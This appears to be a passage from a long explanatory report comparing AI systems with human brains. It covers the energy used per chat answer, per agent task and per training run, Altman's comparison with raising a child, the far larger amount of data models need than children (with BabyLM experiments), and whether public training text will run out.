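OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain how the company calculated this. He published the figure before OpenAI released GPT-5, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. The figure would be weak evidence on its own, but other groups have reached similar results using different methods. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, by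 Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), estimates a median of 0.31 watt-hours for very large models, based on the speed and power of the computers that run them. Bahi found five independent estimates for standard commercial chatbots, all between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. An older, widely quoted figure of 3 watt-hours came from a 2023 calculation based on early assumptions about the hardware.

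Answers take much more energy when the model reasons at length before replying, because it generates many tokens that the user may never see. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that outputs 15 times longer than usual would raise the median energy per answer to 3.91 watt-hours. Bahi gives 4.7 watt-hours for a reasoning answer, with a range of 1.1 to 34. However, nine of the ten estimates behind that figure come from one modelling study.

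The table converts Bahi's reference values into the time a person would take to use the same energy, at 20 watts for the brain alone or 100 watts for the whole body.

| Task | Energy | Brain alone | Whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 watt-hours | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 watt-hours | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 watt-hours | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
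| One session with a coding agent | 321 watt-hours | 16 hours | 3.2 hours |
| One developer's day of using coding agents | 2,150 watt-hours | 4.5 days | 21.5 hours |

A machine uses less energy than a person whenever the person would need longer than the time shown. That is probably true of most written chat answers, since few people could write a couple of hundred useful words in a minute. The bottom three rows are harder to judge and rest on much weaker evidence.

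### Agents on long tasks

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies should account for their AI emissions, estimates that an agent uses 50 to 500 watt-hours on a job in which it calls a large model 5 to 50 times. People often compare this range with the energy a brain uses in seven hours of work, which is about 140 watt-hours.

In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates the electricity used by eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used 170 kilowatt-hours, or about 150 watt-hours per prompt.

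About 96 per cent of those tokens were text that the agent was rereading, because it goes back over its accumulated notes at every step. Only 0.4 per cent were words it wrote. Companies store the results of earlier reading, so rereading takes less energy, but they don't publish how much less. Hausfather assumed that it takes a tenth of the energy of reading fresh text. If it takes 1 per cent, the estimate per prompt is 60 watt-hours, and if it takes 25 per cent, the estimate is 290.

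Bahi takes the figure of 150 watt-hours for one agent task from this same analysis, so the two figures are not independent. The values for a session and a day are based on logs from Hausfather and one other user, and Bahi calls them the least certain in the database.

Direct measurements exist for smaller agents. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) metered 832 runs in which an agent on a local machine did engineering work. The median run used 17 watt-hours for the quickest kind of task and 98 for the slowest. A brain would take about 50 minutes and 5 hours, respectively, to use the same amounts. Unsuccessful runs often used more energy than successful ones, with the average ranging from 0.94 to 2.9 times as much depending on the test, so the energy per completed job is higher than the energy per run.

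Measuring only the graphics chips misses much of the energy an agent uses. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that other parts of the system accounted for 41 to 45 per cent of the energy. The graphics chips may sit idle while an agent runs programs and reads files. Each turn also tends to use more energy than the one before, as the agent's accumulated text grows.

Larger projects can use substantial amounts of energy. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes 15 days in which Claude Opus 5.5 helped to write a software package in seven programming languages, with one main session directing 166 smaller ones. The main session used an estimated 70 kilowatt-hours, as much as ten human brains use in the same 15 days. Thirteen of the smaller sessions worked on the Kotlin version and used another 15 kilowatt-hours. A programmer's brain would use that much in 94 eight-hour working days, and the programmer's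 whole body in 19.

Nobody timed a programmer writing the same code, and none of these sources compares an agent with a person on the same long task. The agent could use several times more energy than the brain of a person doing the same work, or somewhat less. If we count the person's whole body, the agent uses less energy in more cases.

### The energy used in training

A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Training even early large language models took hundreds of times as much. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) gives 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The calculation uses OpenAI's own figures for the amount of computation, the chips' speed and power use, and the data centre's energy overhead.

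Meta (2025) reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took 30.84 million hours of chip time on processors rated at 700 watts. At full power, the chips would have used 21,588 megawatt-hours. This overstates the chips' own use, but it may omit the energy used by cooling, networking and the other parts of the servers. Meta's method for the previous generation, Llama 2, excluded all three, according to a description quoted in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training* (mrchrisadams, 2024), a question posted to the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

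Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, allowed for these when it estimated the energy used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI. It assumed that the chips averaged three-quarters of their maximum power, that the other hardware roughly doubled the total, and that cooling and power conversion added a fifth. Its estimate was 310,000 megawatt-hours. Epoch AI based the amount of chip time on vague public statements by xAI, so the true figure could be quite different. Applying the same allowances to Llama raises its total to about 39,000 megawatt-hours.

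| Model | Training energy in megawatt-hours | Brains run for 20 years | Bodies run for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 370 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, chips only | 21,588 | 6,200 | 1,200 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with Epoch AI's allowances | 39,000 | 11,000 | 2,300 |
| Grok 4 | 310,000 | 88,000 | 18,000 |

Even a small model can take far more energy to train than a human body uses in 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion weights takes as much energy as the body uses in that time, which would be about 22 megawatt-hours. But by Meta's figures, the chips that trained the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion weights, could have used around 1,000 megawatt-hours. Developers now train small models on far more text than they once did, so the number of weights is a poor guide to the energy training takes.

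### Spreading training over many copies

Once a model is trained, a company can run as many copies as it has computers for, whereas raising a person produces only one working brain. According to the table, training Grok 4 used as much energy as 88,000 human brains use while growing up. If copies of the model did the work of 88,000 people over the same working lives, the training energy per worker would be the same for the model as for humans.

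Models don't last as long as a human career, though. Spread over 40 years of work, the energy a brain uses in its first 20 years comes to about 88 kilowatt-hours per year. If a model took as much energy to train as Grok 4 and its developer replaced it after a year, it would have to do the work of 3.5 million people to match that figure. Counting the energy used by the whole body, instead of just the brain, lowers the number to about 700,000 people.

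If a model of that size answered a billion messages a day for a year, its training energy would come to 0.85 watt-hours per message, more than twice the 0.34 watt-hours needed to produce the answer. For Llama, counting only the energy used by the chips, the figure would be 0.06 watt-hours. So training energy isn't always negligible even when a model has very many users, and a model with few users may never be useful enough to justify the energy used to train it.

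Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI, reports that the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of the computing that three AI companies used for research and development. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and models that the companies never released. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply from a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours when a share of development is included, which is as much as a brain uses in less than two minutes.

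### Altman's comparison with raising a person

At an event in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman defended AI's electricity use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he cited 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Altman preferred to compare the energy a trained model and a grown person each use to answer a question, and said AI had "probably" caught up by that measure.

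That last claim holds for short written answers. At 0.34 watt-hours per answer, the model uses less energy than a person's brain if the person needs more than a minute, and less than their whole body if they need more than 12 seconds. There is too little evidence to say whether the claim holds for long tasks done by agents.

The comparison with raising a child supports Altman's case much less. Training a large model takes thousands of times more energy than a childhood, before dividing by the number of users. Including the energy people used over the course of evolution reverses the result. If 100 billion people had each run a brain for 20 years, they would have used about 350,000 terawatt-hours, roughly a million times as much as Grok 4's training. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so if our ancestors' energy counts toward the energy needed to produce a human mind, it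 should count toward the model's too.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports criticism of the comparison from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. One good objection is that parents don't feed children in order to get questions answered. A person who loses a job to an AI system still eats, so the system's electricity use adds to the energy used to feed that person. This makes the comparison nearly irrelevant to concerns about power stations or the climate. The objection is weaker against Altman's narrower claim about efficiency, which concerns the energy needed to do a piece of work, not the total the world consumes.

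### How the answer changes with what is counted

Much of the disagreement about how much energy AI and brains use comes from people counting different things. The examples of a Google prompt and a person's minute of speech show how much the estimate for each can change depending on what is counted.

| What the figure includes | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| Gemini prompt: chips in the most efficient data centres | 0.10 |
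| Gemini prompt: chips in all data centres | 0.14 |
| The same, with the other parts of the servers | 0.20 |
| The same, with idle machines kept in reserve | 0.22 |
| The same, with cooling and power conversion | 0.24 |
| Free chatbot reply with a share of development (Ostrovsky) | 0.6 |
| Person speaking for a minute: extra brain energy only | 0.02 or less |
| Person speaking for a minute: whole brain | 0.33 |
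| Person speaking for a minute: whole body | 1.7 |

The brain looks more efficient if only its extra energy use is compared with the machine's total energy use, but comparing the whole body with the chips alone favours the machine by more than ten to one. For most purposes, it seems fairest to compare the whole brain or body with the whole data centre, since neither can work without its supporting parts.

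None of these figures includes the energy used to make the hardware, and Bahi found no estimate of energy per task that does. Elsworth and colleagues do count manufacture in their figures for greenhouse gases, in a category that makes up about 30 per cent of the emissions from a prompt. That share is large partly because they give Google credit for buying clean electricity, which reduces the other emissions.

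An estimate of the energy a human uses could also include the person's heating, travel and shopping. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites a 2024 study in which AI emitted up to 1,500 times less greenhouse gas per page than human writers. It is hard to get a ratio that large from the energy used by the writer's brain, or even whole body. An hour of writing takes 100 watt-hours of bodily energy, about 300 times the energy of a short chat answer. The comparison presumably includes much of what the writer consumes just by living, most of which would continue if the writer stopped writing.

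### Why brains use so little

Machines can use nearly as little energy per word as a brain, but only under favourable conditions. Researchers still study the brain for ways to save energy because it produces words while also learning, controlling a body and serving only one user.

One reason the brain uses little energy is that its cells rarely fire. Chiel and colleagues explain that the energy needed to send a signal favours low firing rates, even though neurons can fire much faster. Olin-Ammentorp cites an average of 0.7 times a second, while a typical neuron receives about 4,200 signals a second. Most of these signals have no effect because those that encourage firing are closely balanced by those that suppress it. AI networks also contain many inactive units, and newer chips can skip some of the resulting multiplications by zero, but much of the hardware still does every calculation.

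The brain's connections are also sparse. Each neuron in the thinking parts of the brain can receive signals from about 10,000 others, out of tens of billions. Standard AI chips multiply full tables of numbers, in which every input may affect every output. Chiel and colleagues reproduce an analysis in which the chips' energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons, so that doubling the neurons quadruples it, while the brain's energy use grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

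The brain also stores information where it uses it, because the synapse that passes on a signal also holds the connection's strength. A graphics chip keeps most of a model's weights in memory separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic, and moving them to those circuits takes time and energy. Batching reduces the time and energy per user by moving the weights once for many users' requests. A robot that has to respond at once to what it alone sees can't wait for a batch, so it loses much of that saving.

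In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) sort the brain's methods into its architecture, its signalling and its ways of learning. They also note that the brain's energy use changes little between activities. They suggest that background processes resembling rest prepare the brain for active work, which then takes little extra energy. If so, counting only the increase during a task makes the brain look more efficient than it is, because some of the work was done beforehand.

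The brain's lead in energy efficiency has become fairly small for individual operations. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain carries out between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations a second for each watt. Most of 170 AI chips fell below the lower figure, but some that use less precise numbers approached or exceeded it. This comparison counts a signal crossing a synapse as one multiplication, which Olin-Ammentorp admits is a drastic simplification. The gap is widest in learning, because training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights on huge amounts of text, while a brain can change only the connections that matter to an experience.

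### How fast efficiency is improving

In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues measured progress by dividing a model's accuracy by the power it draws. They tested small models that can run on a personal computer, using about a million questions from real conversations and from collections of reasoning and knowledge problems. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

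Accuracy per joule rose much more, by a factor of 18, because newer chips finished the work faster as well as drawing less power. A watt measures only the rate of energy use, so accuracy per watt doesn't reflect the gain in speed. Accuracy per joule is more useful for comparisons with a brain doing a task.

Over the same period, the share of questions on which the small models matched or beat much larger ones rose from 23.2 to 71.3 per cent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mainly tested single questions and answers, so the results may not carry over to long projects. They also used another AI model to judge the chat replies.

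Elsworth and colleagues report an even faster improvement at Google, where the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Changes to the models accounted for a factor of 23, and keeping the machines busier accounted for another factor of 1.4. Some of the reduction came from using smaller models for most requests, so the same model did not necessarily become 33 times more efficient. A company also can't repeat many of these savings every year. Oviedo and colleagues still think better models, software and hardware could bring a further 8- to 20-fold reduction.

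Chip efficiency improves more slowly. The Climate Brink cites a doubling about every two years, somewhat faster than the three years Krauss assumed. The larger difference from Krauss's forecast is that software has also improved, so models need fewer operations to produce an equally good answer.

These savings have not reduced total energy use, because people ask more questions, models reason for longer, and agents turn one request into dozens of model calls. By Bahi's figures, one agent task uses 440 times as much energy as one short chat answer. Even after a 33-fold saving like Google's, the agent task would use about 13 times as much energy as the chat answer did before the saving.

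### Is electricity supply slowing AI down?

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's total, according to Brookings, an American research institute. Their use had grown by 12 per cent a year since 2017. The International Energy Agency (IEA) has since put growth in 2025 at 17 per cent, according to glia.ca (2026), a website that collects figures on AI's footprint. The consultancy Gartner expects use to rise by 26 per cent in 2026, to 565 terawatt-hours, with servers built for AI using 31 per cent of that total, according to figures Bahi collected.

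Forecasts of data centres' energy use have a poor record. One estimate that Brookings quotes had data centres using close to 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026, nearly twice what Gartner now expects. Even for 2030, the IEA's main projection is lower, at 945 terawatt-hours.

The yearly increases in AI's electricity use are getting larger, which suggests that electricity is not yet stopping AI's growth, though supply could still be slowing it. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have struggled to connect new data centres to the grid, and that many have turned to generating their own power, usually from natural gas. xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days. According to glia.ca, the IEA expects American data centres to have between 15 and 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030.

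Companies have a strong reason to get around the shortage, because electricity is a small part of their costs. Epoch AI puts the total cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. At the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour it assumes, the electricity would have cost $25 million to $62 million. A developer could therefore pay twice the usual price for power and add only 5 to 13 per cent to the total cost.

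The limit could tighten if the recent trend continues. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, and Ostrovsky calculates that one training run could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the 7 gigawatts of the largest American power plant. Developers could divide the work among several sites. Together, American AI data centres might need 100 gigawatts by then. Ostrovsky thinks the country will "probably" produce enough electricity, since its output has not grown for decades largely because demand was lacking.

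An electricity shortage would restrict mass use long before it restricted any single use. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day and asked for twenty short answers, the AI systems would draw about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres are expected to average in 2026. One such agent task uses 150 watt-hours, which costs about 2.5 cents at the American household price of 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. High demand might raise that price or force companies to ration access, but an attacker who needs a few hundred runs would still spend less than $10 on electricity.

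## Experiments on how much data children and language models need

Step 2 of the sceptical argument also concerns data. A child learns to talk after hearing tens of millions of words, while developers train large language models on trillions. When researchers train small models on about as many words as a child hears, the models learn much of ordinary grammar but little about the world. Whether this need for data will hold AI back depends on how much usable text is left and how much training material models can produce themselves.

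### The size of the gap

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) report in *Baby Scale* that children receive 10⁷ to 10⁸ words during early development, while modern language models are trained on 10¹² to 10¹³. By these figures, a model gets between 10,000 and a million times as many words as a child.

The ratio shrinks as the child gets older. Frank (2026) estimates in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, or at most 30 to 40 million by age three. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) give a figure of about 50 million by age five in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*. By that age, children's grasp of sentence structure resembles an adult's. A common figure for age 13 is 100 million. The last row of the table assumes 7 million words a year for 80 years.

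| Age | Words heard | Ratio for a model trained on 10¹² words | Ratio for a model trained on 10¹³ words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 million at most | at least 28,000 | at least 280,000 |
| 5 | 50 million | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 13 | 100 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 80 | 560 million | 1,800 | 18,000 |

The figures for children are rough. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites a 2017 study for a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million by age 13. Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon a Time*, extrapolate from the same study and get 100 million to a billion. But even a billion words is a ten-thousandth of what the largest models train on.

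Model training sets vary just as widely in size. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a typical range of 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. A token is about 0.8 of an English word, so 10¹³ words is near the top of that range. To get a ratio of 3,000, Agoston assumes a model trained on 3 billion words, a tiny amount by current standards.

### Small models on a child's allowance of words

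The gap doesn't show how much of the text a model needs, so researchers test this by training models on far less. Since 2023, many have done so through the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition in which entrants train a model on either at most 10 million words or at most 100 million. The standard 100-million-word collection for 2025 included 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles, with most of the rest from a simplified Wikipedia and recorded dialogue.

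The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair differs in one grammatical detail, as in "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and the model scores a point if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Bazin and colleagues treat 90 per cent as roughly the score of an individual adult, based on 20 paid participants who each judged 335 pairs. The participants' pooled answers scored 96 per cent.

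The best models in the review by Bazin and colleagues are versions of GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 challenge. They scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden inside a sentence. GPT-2, an older design that only predicts the next word, scored 75 per cent after 100 million.

Progress since then has been modest. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the best new entry in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on a group of language tests, while a version of the previous year's winner averaged 63.0. With 10 million words, the best new entry was ahead by one point, at 58.3. Many teams tried ordering the training text by difficulty, but changing the model's design or what it had to predict generally worked better.

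The organisers had also limited each model to ten passes through its text, because extra passes had helped teams with more computing power. A model with 100 million words of text can still process a billion, ten times as many as a 13-year-old has heard, so "child-sized" describes only the amount of distinct text.

BabyLM kept this limit in 2026 and added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the 100-million-word track was 80.75 per cent by 6 May. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a model came eighth of 127 entries on BLiMP in the 10-million-word track, with 72.34 per cent. The GPT-2 baseline scored 65.23 per cent.

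The same model came sixth on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge about people, objects and space, but it scored only 52.93 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The GPT-2 baseline scored 50.63. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model with 12 million weights that scored 71.19 on grammar and 49.10 on world knowledge. Models trained on 10 million words can therefore learn a good deal about which sentences are grammatical but almost nothing about which situations are plausible.

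### Models trained on what particular children heard

BabyLM's text comes from many sources, and no child heard that mixture. In March 2026, Feng and colleagues instead trained models on transcripts of videos recorded from the point of view of children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking homes. They trained one model on each family's transcripts, others on mixtures of families, and one on all 20 families. They repeated this with two sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT.

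The larger GPT-2 averaged 55.2 per cent on Zorro, a grammar test with a small vocabulary, when trained on a single family's speech (142,000 tokens on average). It scored 58.1 per cent when trained on the family with the most speech, about 726,000 tokens, and 67.1 per cent when trained on all the families together, 2.8 million tokens. The models' world knowledge stayed at chance however much family speech they received. They barely scored above 50 per cent on a test of whether they know that a type of thing inherits the properties of its category, as a robin has those of a bird.

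These models had far less to learn from than the children did, so their low scores don't show what a model would learn from everything a child hears. By Frank's figures, even the largest family's transcript amounts to between a few weeks and several months of a child's listening. Feng and colleagues also trained models on 10 to 200 million tokens of invented conversations between children and carers, written by the language model GPT-4. Scores on all four tests rose steadily each time the researchers multiplied the data. They suggest that the invented conversations cover a wider range of subjects than talk at home.

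The content of the speech also mattered. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families differed by several points, and variety in word combinations and sentence structure helped to predict which did better. Feng and colleagues also tested whether the probability a model gave to a word predicted the age at which children start to say it. It did no better than the word's frequency, so the models revealed little about the order in which children learn words.

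### Children learn faster as they go

One possible reason that children need so little data is that they become better at learning. In August 2026, Frank tested this with vocabulary checklists that parents had filled in repeatedly for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The analysis treats each word as having a difficulty, δ, and each child as having an ability, θ, that grows with age:

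P(child says the word) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

θ = ξ + κ log(t / a₀) + log H

Here t is the child's age, a₀ is a fixed reference age, H is a constant for waking hours, and ξ is the child's basic efficiency at learning. The important number is κ. If κ is 1, each hour of listening adds the same amount of evidence about a word throughout childhood, and if κ is above 1, later hours add more.

In this equation, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to the power κ, and Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If κ were 1, doubling a child's age would double the odds, but with κ at 10.6 it multiplies them by about 1,550. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can pick up "ibex" from a few mentions at the zoo.

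Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly each word became predictable. The values of κ clustered around 1. To rule out an effect of repeated passes over the same text, Frank also trained separate models on increasing amounts of text, and the values still clustered around 1.

This agrees with the usual formula for how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as its training data grows:

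L = E + B / D^β

D is the amount of data, E is the loss that no amount of data can remove, and B and β are constants. Every doubling of D removes the same fraction of the loss above E, whether the model has read a million words or a trillion. If β were 0.3, that fraction would be about 19 per cent. The children removed a growing fraction as they heard more.

The difference between children and these models is large, but its cause is uncertain. Children's brains mature as they gain experience, and older children recognise words faster and use the words they know to work out new ones. Frank used observational data and could not separate these effects. The checklists also record what children say, so some of the acceleration may come from getting better at speaking. The models were small and trained on only child-sized amounts of text, which leaves open whether a much larger model becomes a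 faster learner.

### How much data grammar takes

Linguists have disagreed for decades about whether children could learn grammar just from what they hear. Noam Chomsky argued that the speech around a child fits countless possible grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. Language models have no such built-in constraints, and some researchers say their success refutes Chomsky's argument.

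In September 2026, Bazin and colleagues concluded from a review of small-model experiments that the refutation fails. No model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human level on any test of grammar. The models did worst on rarer constructions. To turn "the boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. Models trained on 9.6 million words of speech with children did not reliably learn to follow the structure of the sentence. On a test built around such cases, GPT-2 scored 65 per cent after 10 million words and was hardly better than chance at forming questions. Increasing the text to 50 million words didn't help with questions.

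Bazin and colleagues add that these results don't prove Chomsky right, since a better learning method without built-in grammar might still succeed. They also doubt that the models learn as children do. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better or worse on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

In July 2026, *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) measured grammar over a much longer course of training. It used Pythia, a family of small open models from 2023 whose developers saved copies at many points during training. The version with 160 million weights started at chance on BLiMP and reached 74.4 per cent after 300 billion tokens, or about 230 billion words. Saldaña Ulloa notes that this is 1,000 to 10,000 times the 100 million words a child has heard by age 13, but calls the comparison illustrative because web text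 differs so much from a child's experience.

However, comparing the Pythia results with those from BabyLM suggests that a model needs far fewer than 230 billion words to reach that score.

| Learner | Words in the training text | BLiMP score, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81 |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86 |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 230 billion | 74 |
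| Pythia, 410 million weights | 230 billion | 81 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion weights | 230 billion | 82 |
| Individual adults | not applicable | about 90 |

GPT-2 is close in size to the smallest Pythia model in the table and did about as well with less than a two-thousandth of the text. GPT-BERT did better than all three Pythia models after 100 million words, and about as well as the larger two after 10 million. The teams trained and tested their models somewhat differently, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the overall pattern agrees with Charpentier and colleagues' report that some BabyLM entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP. For common grammar, the training method and the size of the model can matter more than a thousandfold increase in text. This is not true of rare constructions, and Bazin and colleagues conclude that consistently high scores still require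 "inhuman amounts of data".

### Is a child a fair comparison?

Counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. Parents point at things as they name them, and children can touch what they hear about. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, treat a second of video as equivalent to about 30 tokens. At that rate, a 13-year-old who has been awake 14 hours a day has seen the equivalent of about 7 billion tokens. For a model trained on 10¹³ words, including sight cuts the ratio of the model's data to the child's from 100,000 to about 1,700. The conversion is crude, and counting more tokens per second would narrow the gap further.

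If sight explains much of children's efficiency, giving models pictures should help them, but so far it hasn't at this scale. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry using images beat the organisers' baseline models, and in 2025 the only new entry scored 26.7 on the visual tests, against 49.7 for the better baseline. This is weak evidence against the importance of sight, because few teams tried and the organisers supplied images already processed by a separate program, which may have held the models back. A captioned photograph is also a poor substitute for handling a cup while somebody talks about it.

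Children also get responses to what they say. Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write the continuation of a fairy tale 331,200 times, while a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated each story for readability, coherence and creativity. They then trained the small model to make highly rated stories more likely. With this feedback, a model trained on 90 million words got better ratings than one trained on 500 million words without it. They conclude that the feedback stage, which used only a million words of input, was worth 410 million words of ordinary training.

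That saving is impressive, but its size depends on what counts as data. The 410 million extra words were mostly repeats of the same 90 million, and the student model also trained on up to 33 million tokens of its own writing. The teacher model had been trained on far more text than any child hears, and it both gave the feedback and judged the improvement. The feedback made little difference on most other language tests. Still, the result suggests that some of the gap in data between children and models comes from training models almost entirely to predict text, which developers could change.

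Evolution also complicates the comparison, because a newborn's brain has a structure that evolved over millions of years, while a language model usually starts with random weights. Some of a model's training may therefore go toward learning what evolution has already built into the child's brain. Nobody can express evolution's contribution as a number of words, so this objection makes the ratio harder to interpret but doesn't provide a better one. It also doesn't help a developer who has to train a model from scratch.

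The strongest objection is that the child and the model learn different things. A large model can write in many languages, produce computer code and answer questions about law and medicine, which no five-year-old can do. Since small models can learn much of common grammar from 10 million words, it makes little sense to treat the trillions of other words used to train large models as necessary for learning to speak. A better comparison would measure how many words a child and a model each need to learn the same new subject, which none of these experiments does.

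A trained model can also learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on BabyLM's small amounts of text couldn't do it reliably. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism this requires appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, equivalent to 20 to 40 times the words a 13-year-old has heard.

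Many copies of the model share this preparation, just as they share the energy used in training. A hundred thousand 13-year-olds have together heard about 10 trillion words, as many as one of the largest models trains on. But the model loses what it learns in context when the conversation ends, unless the harness saves it. A few worked examples also don't help in an unfamiliar game where the player has to discover the rules by acting.

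Someone who misuses a finished model doesn't need to supply the trillions of words it was trained on. Low data efficiency is better evidence about step 3, the forecast that AI's limits will last, because developers can't keep multiplying their training data if they run out of text.

### Will the data run out?

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people had produced the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at the same rate, they gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would use up this text between 2026 and 2032. It runs out sooner when companies train small models on more text than is ideal for their size, which they often do because smaller models cost less to run.

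Bengio and colleagues give a much lower estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and say models are already trained on nearly that much. The two estimates differ by a factor of 30, largely because they count different things. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues also put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, and expected developers to exhaust it by 2024. They raised their estimate fivefold after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and papers, and by a further factor of two to five because models can train on the same text more than once without much loss.

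Their first deadline passed because researchers found better ways to use existing text. The largest training sets have around 20 trillion tokens, so the later estimate leaves room for another fifteenfold increase, which is small given that training sets have grown by orders of magnitude.

Developers can also make a model larger without giving it more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computing power before progress levels off. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) explores other ways to get more from a fixed amount of text, including training several models and combining their predictions, then teaching a smaller model to imitate the group.

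Another option is synthetic data, meaning text that AI systems write for training. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output gradually lose the rarer features of human writing, a problem known as model collapse. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a model to turn human-written text into new training text that stays faithful to the original. This makes more use of existing writing, but it can't supply facts that nobody has written down.

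Developers can get around that limit by using tasks with checkable answers. A model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, and a program tests each answer. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the steps behind successful answers more likely, or trains the model on its verified solutions. This way, the model can find a method that no person has written down. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have used millions of such self-generated chains of reasoning to train recent models.

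The approach needs a reliable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It works well in mathematics, programming and formal logic, and researchers are still testing whether models can learn to judge answers where no simple check exists. A shortage of human text would therefore probably slow AI unevenly. It may considerably slow progress in abilities such as managing people or planning years ahead, but have much less effect on finding flaws in software, where developers can generate as many practice problems as they can afford to run.

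## Tests across the range of human mental abilities

GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems but does far worse than ordinary people at understanding the situation shown in a picture. Step 1 of the sceptical argument, that AI reproduces only some of the functions of the human mind, depends on the number and size of such gaps. Two research groups have listed the main human mental abilities so that testers can check AI against each one. The results so far support step 1. Most of the gaps are in seeing, hearing, reacting quickly and remembering, while AI's coverage of language and mathematics is nearly complete.

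### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to quantify the gap. It defines AGI as AI with the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined it in terms of doing paid work cheaply. Its 33 authors include Bengio, who worries a great deal about AI, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

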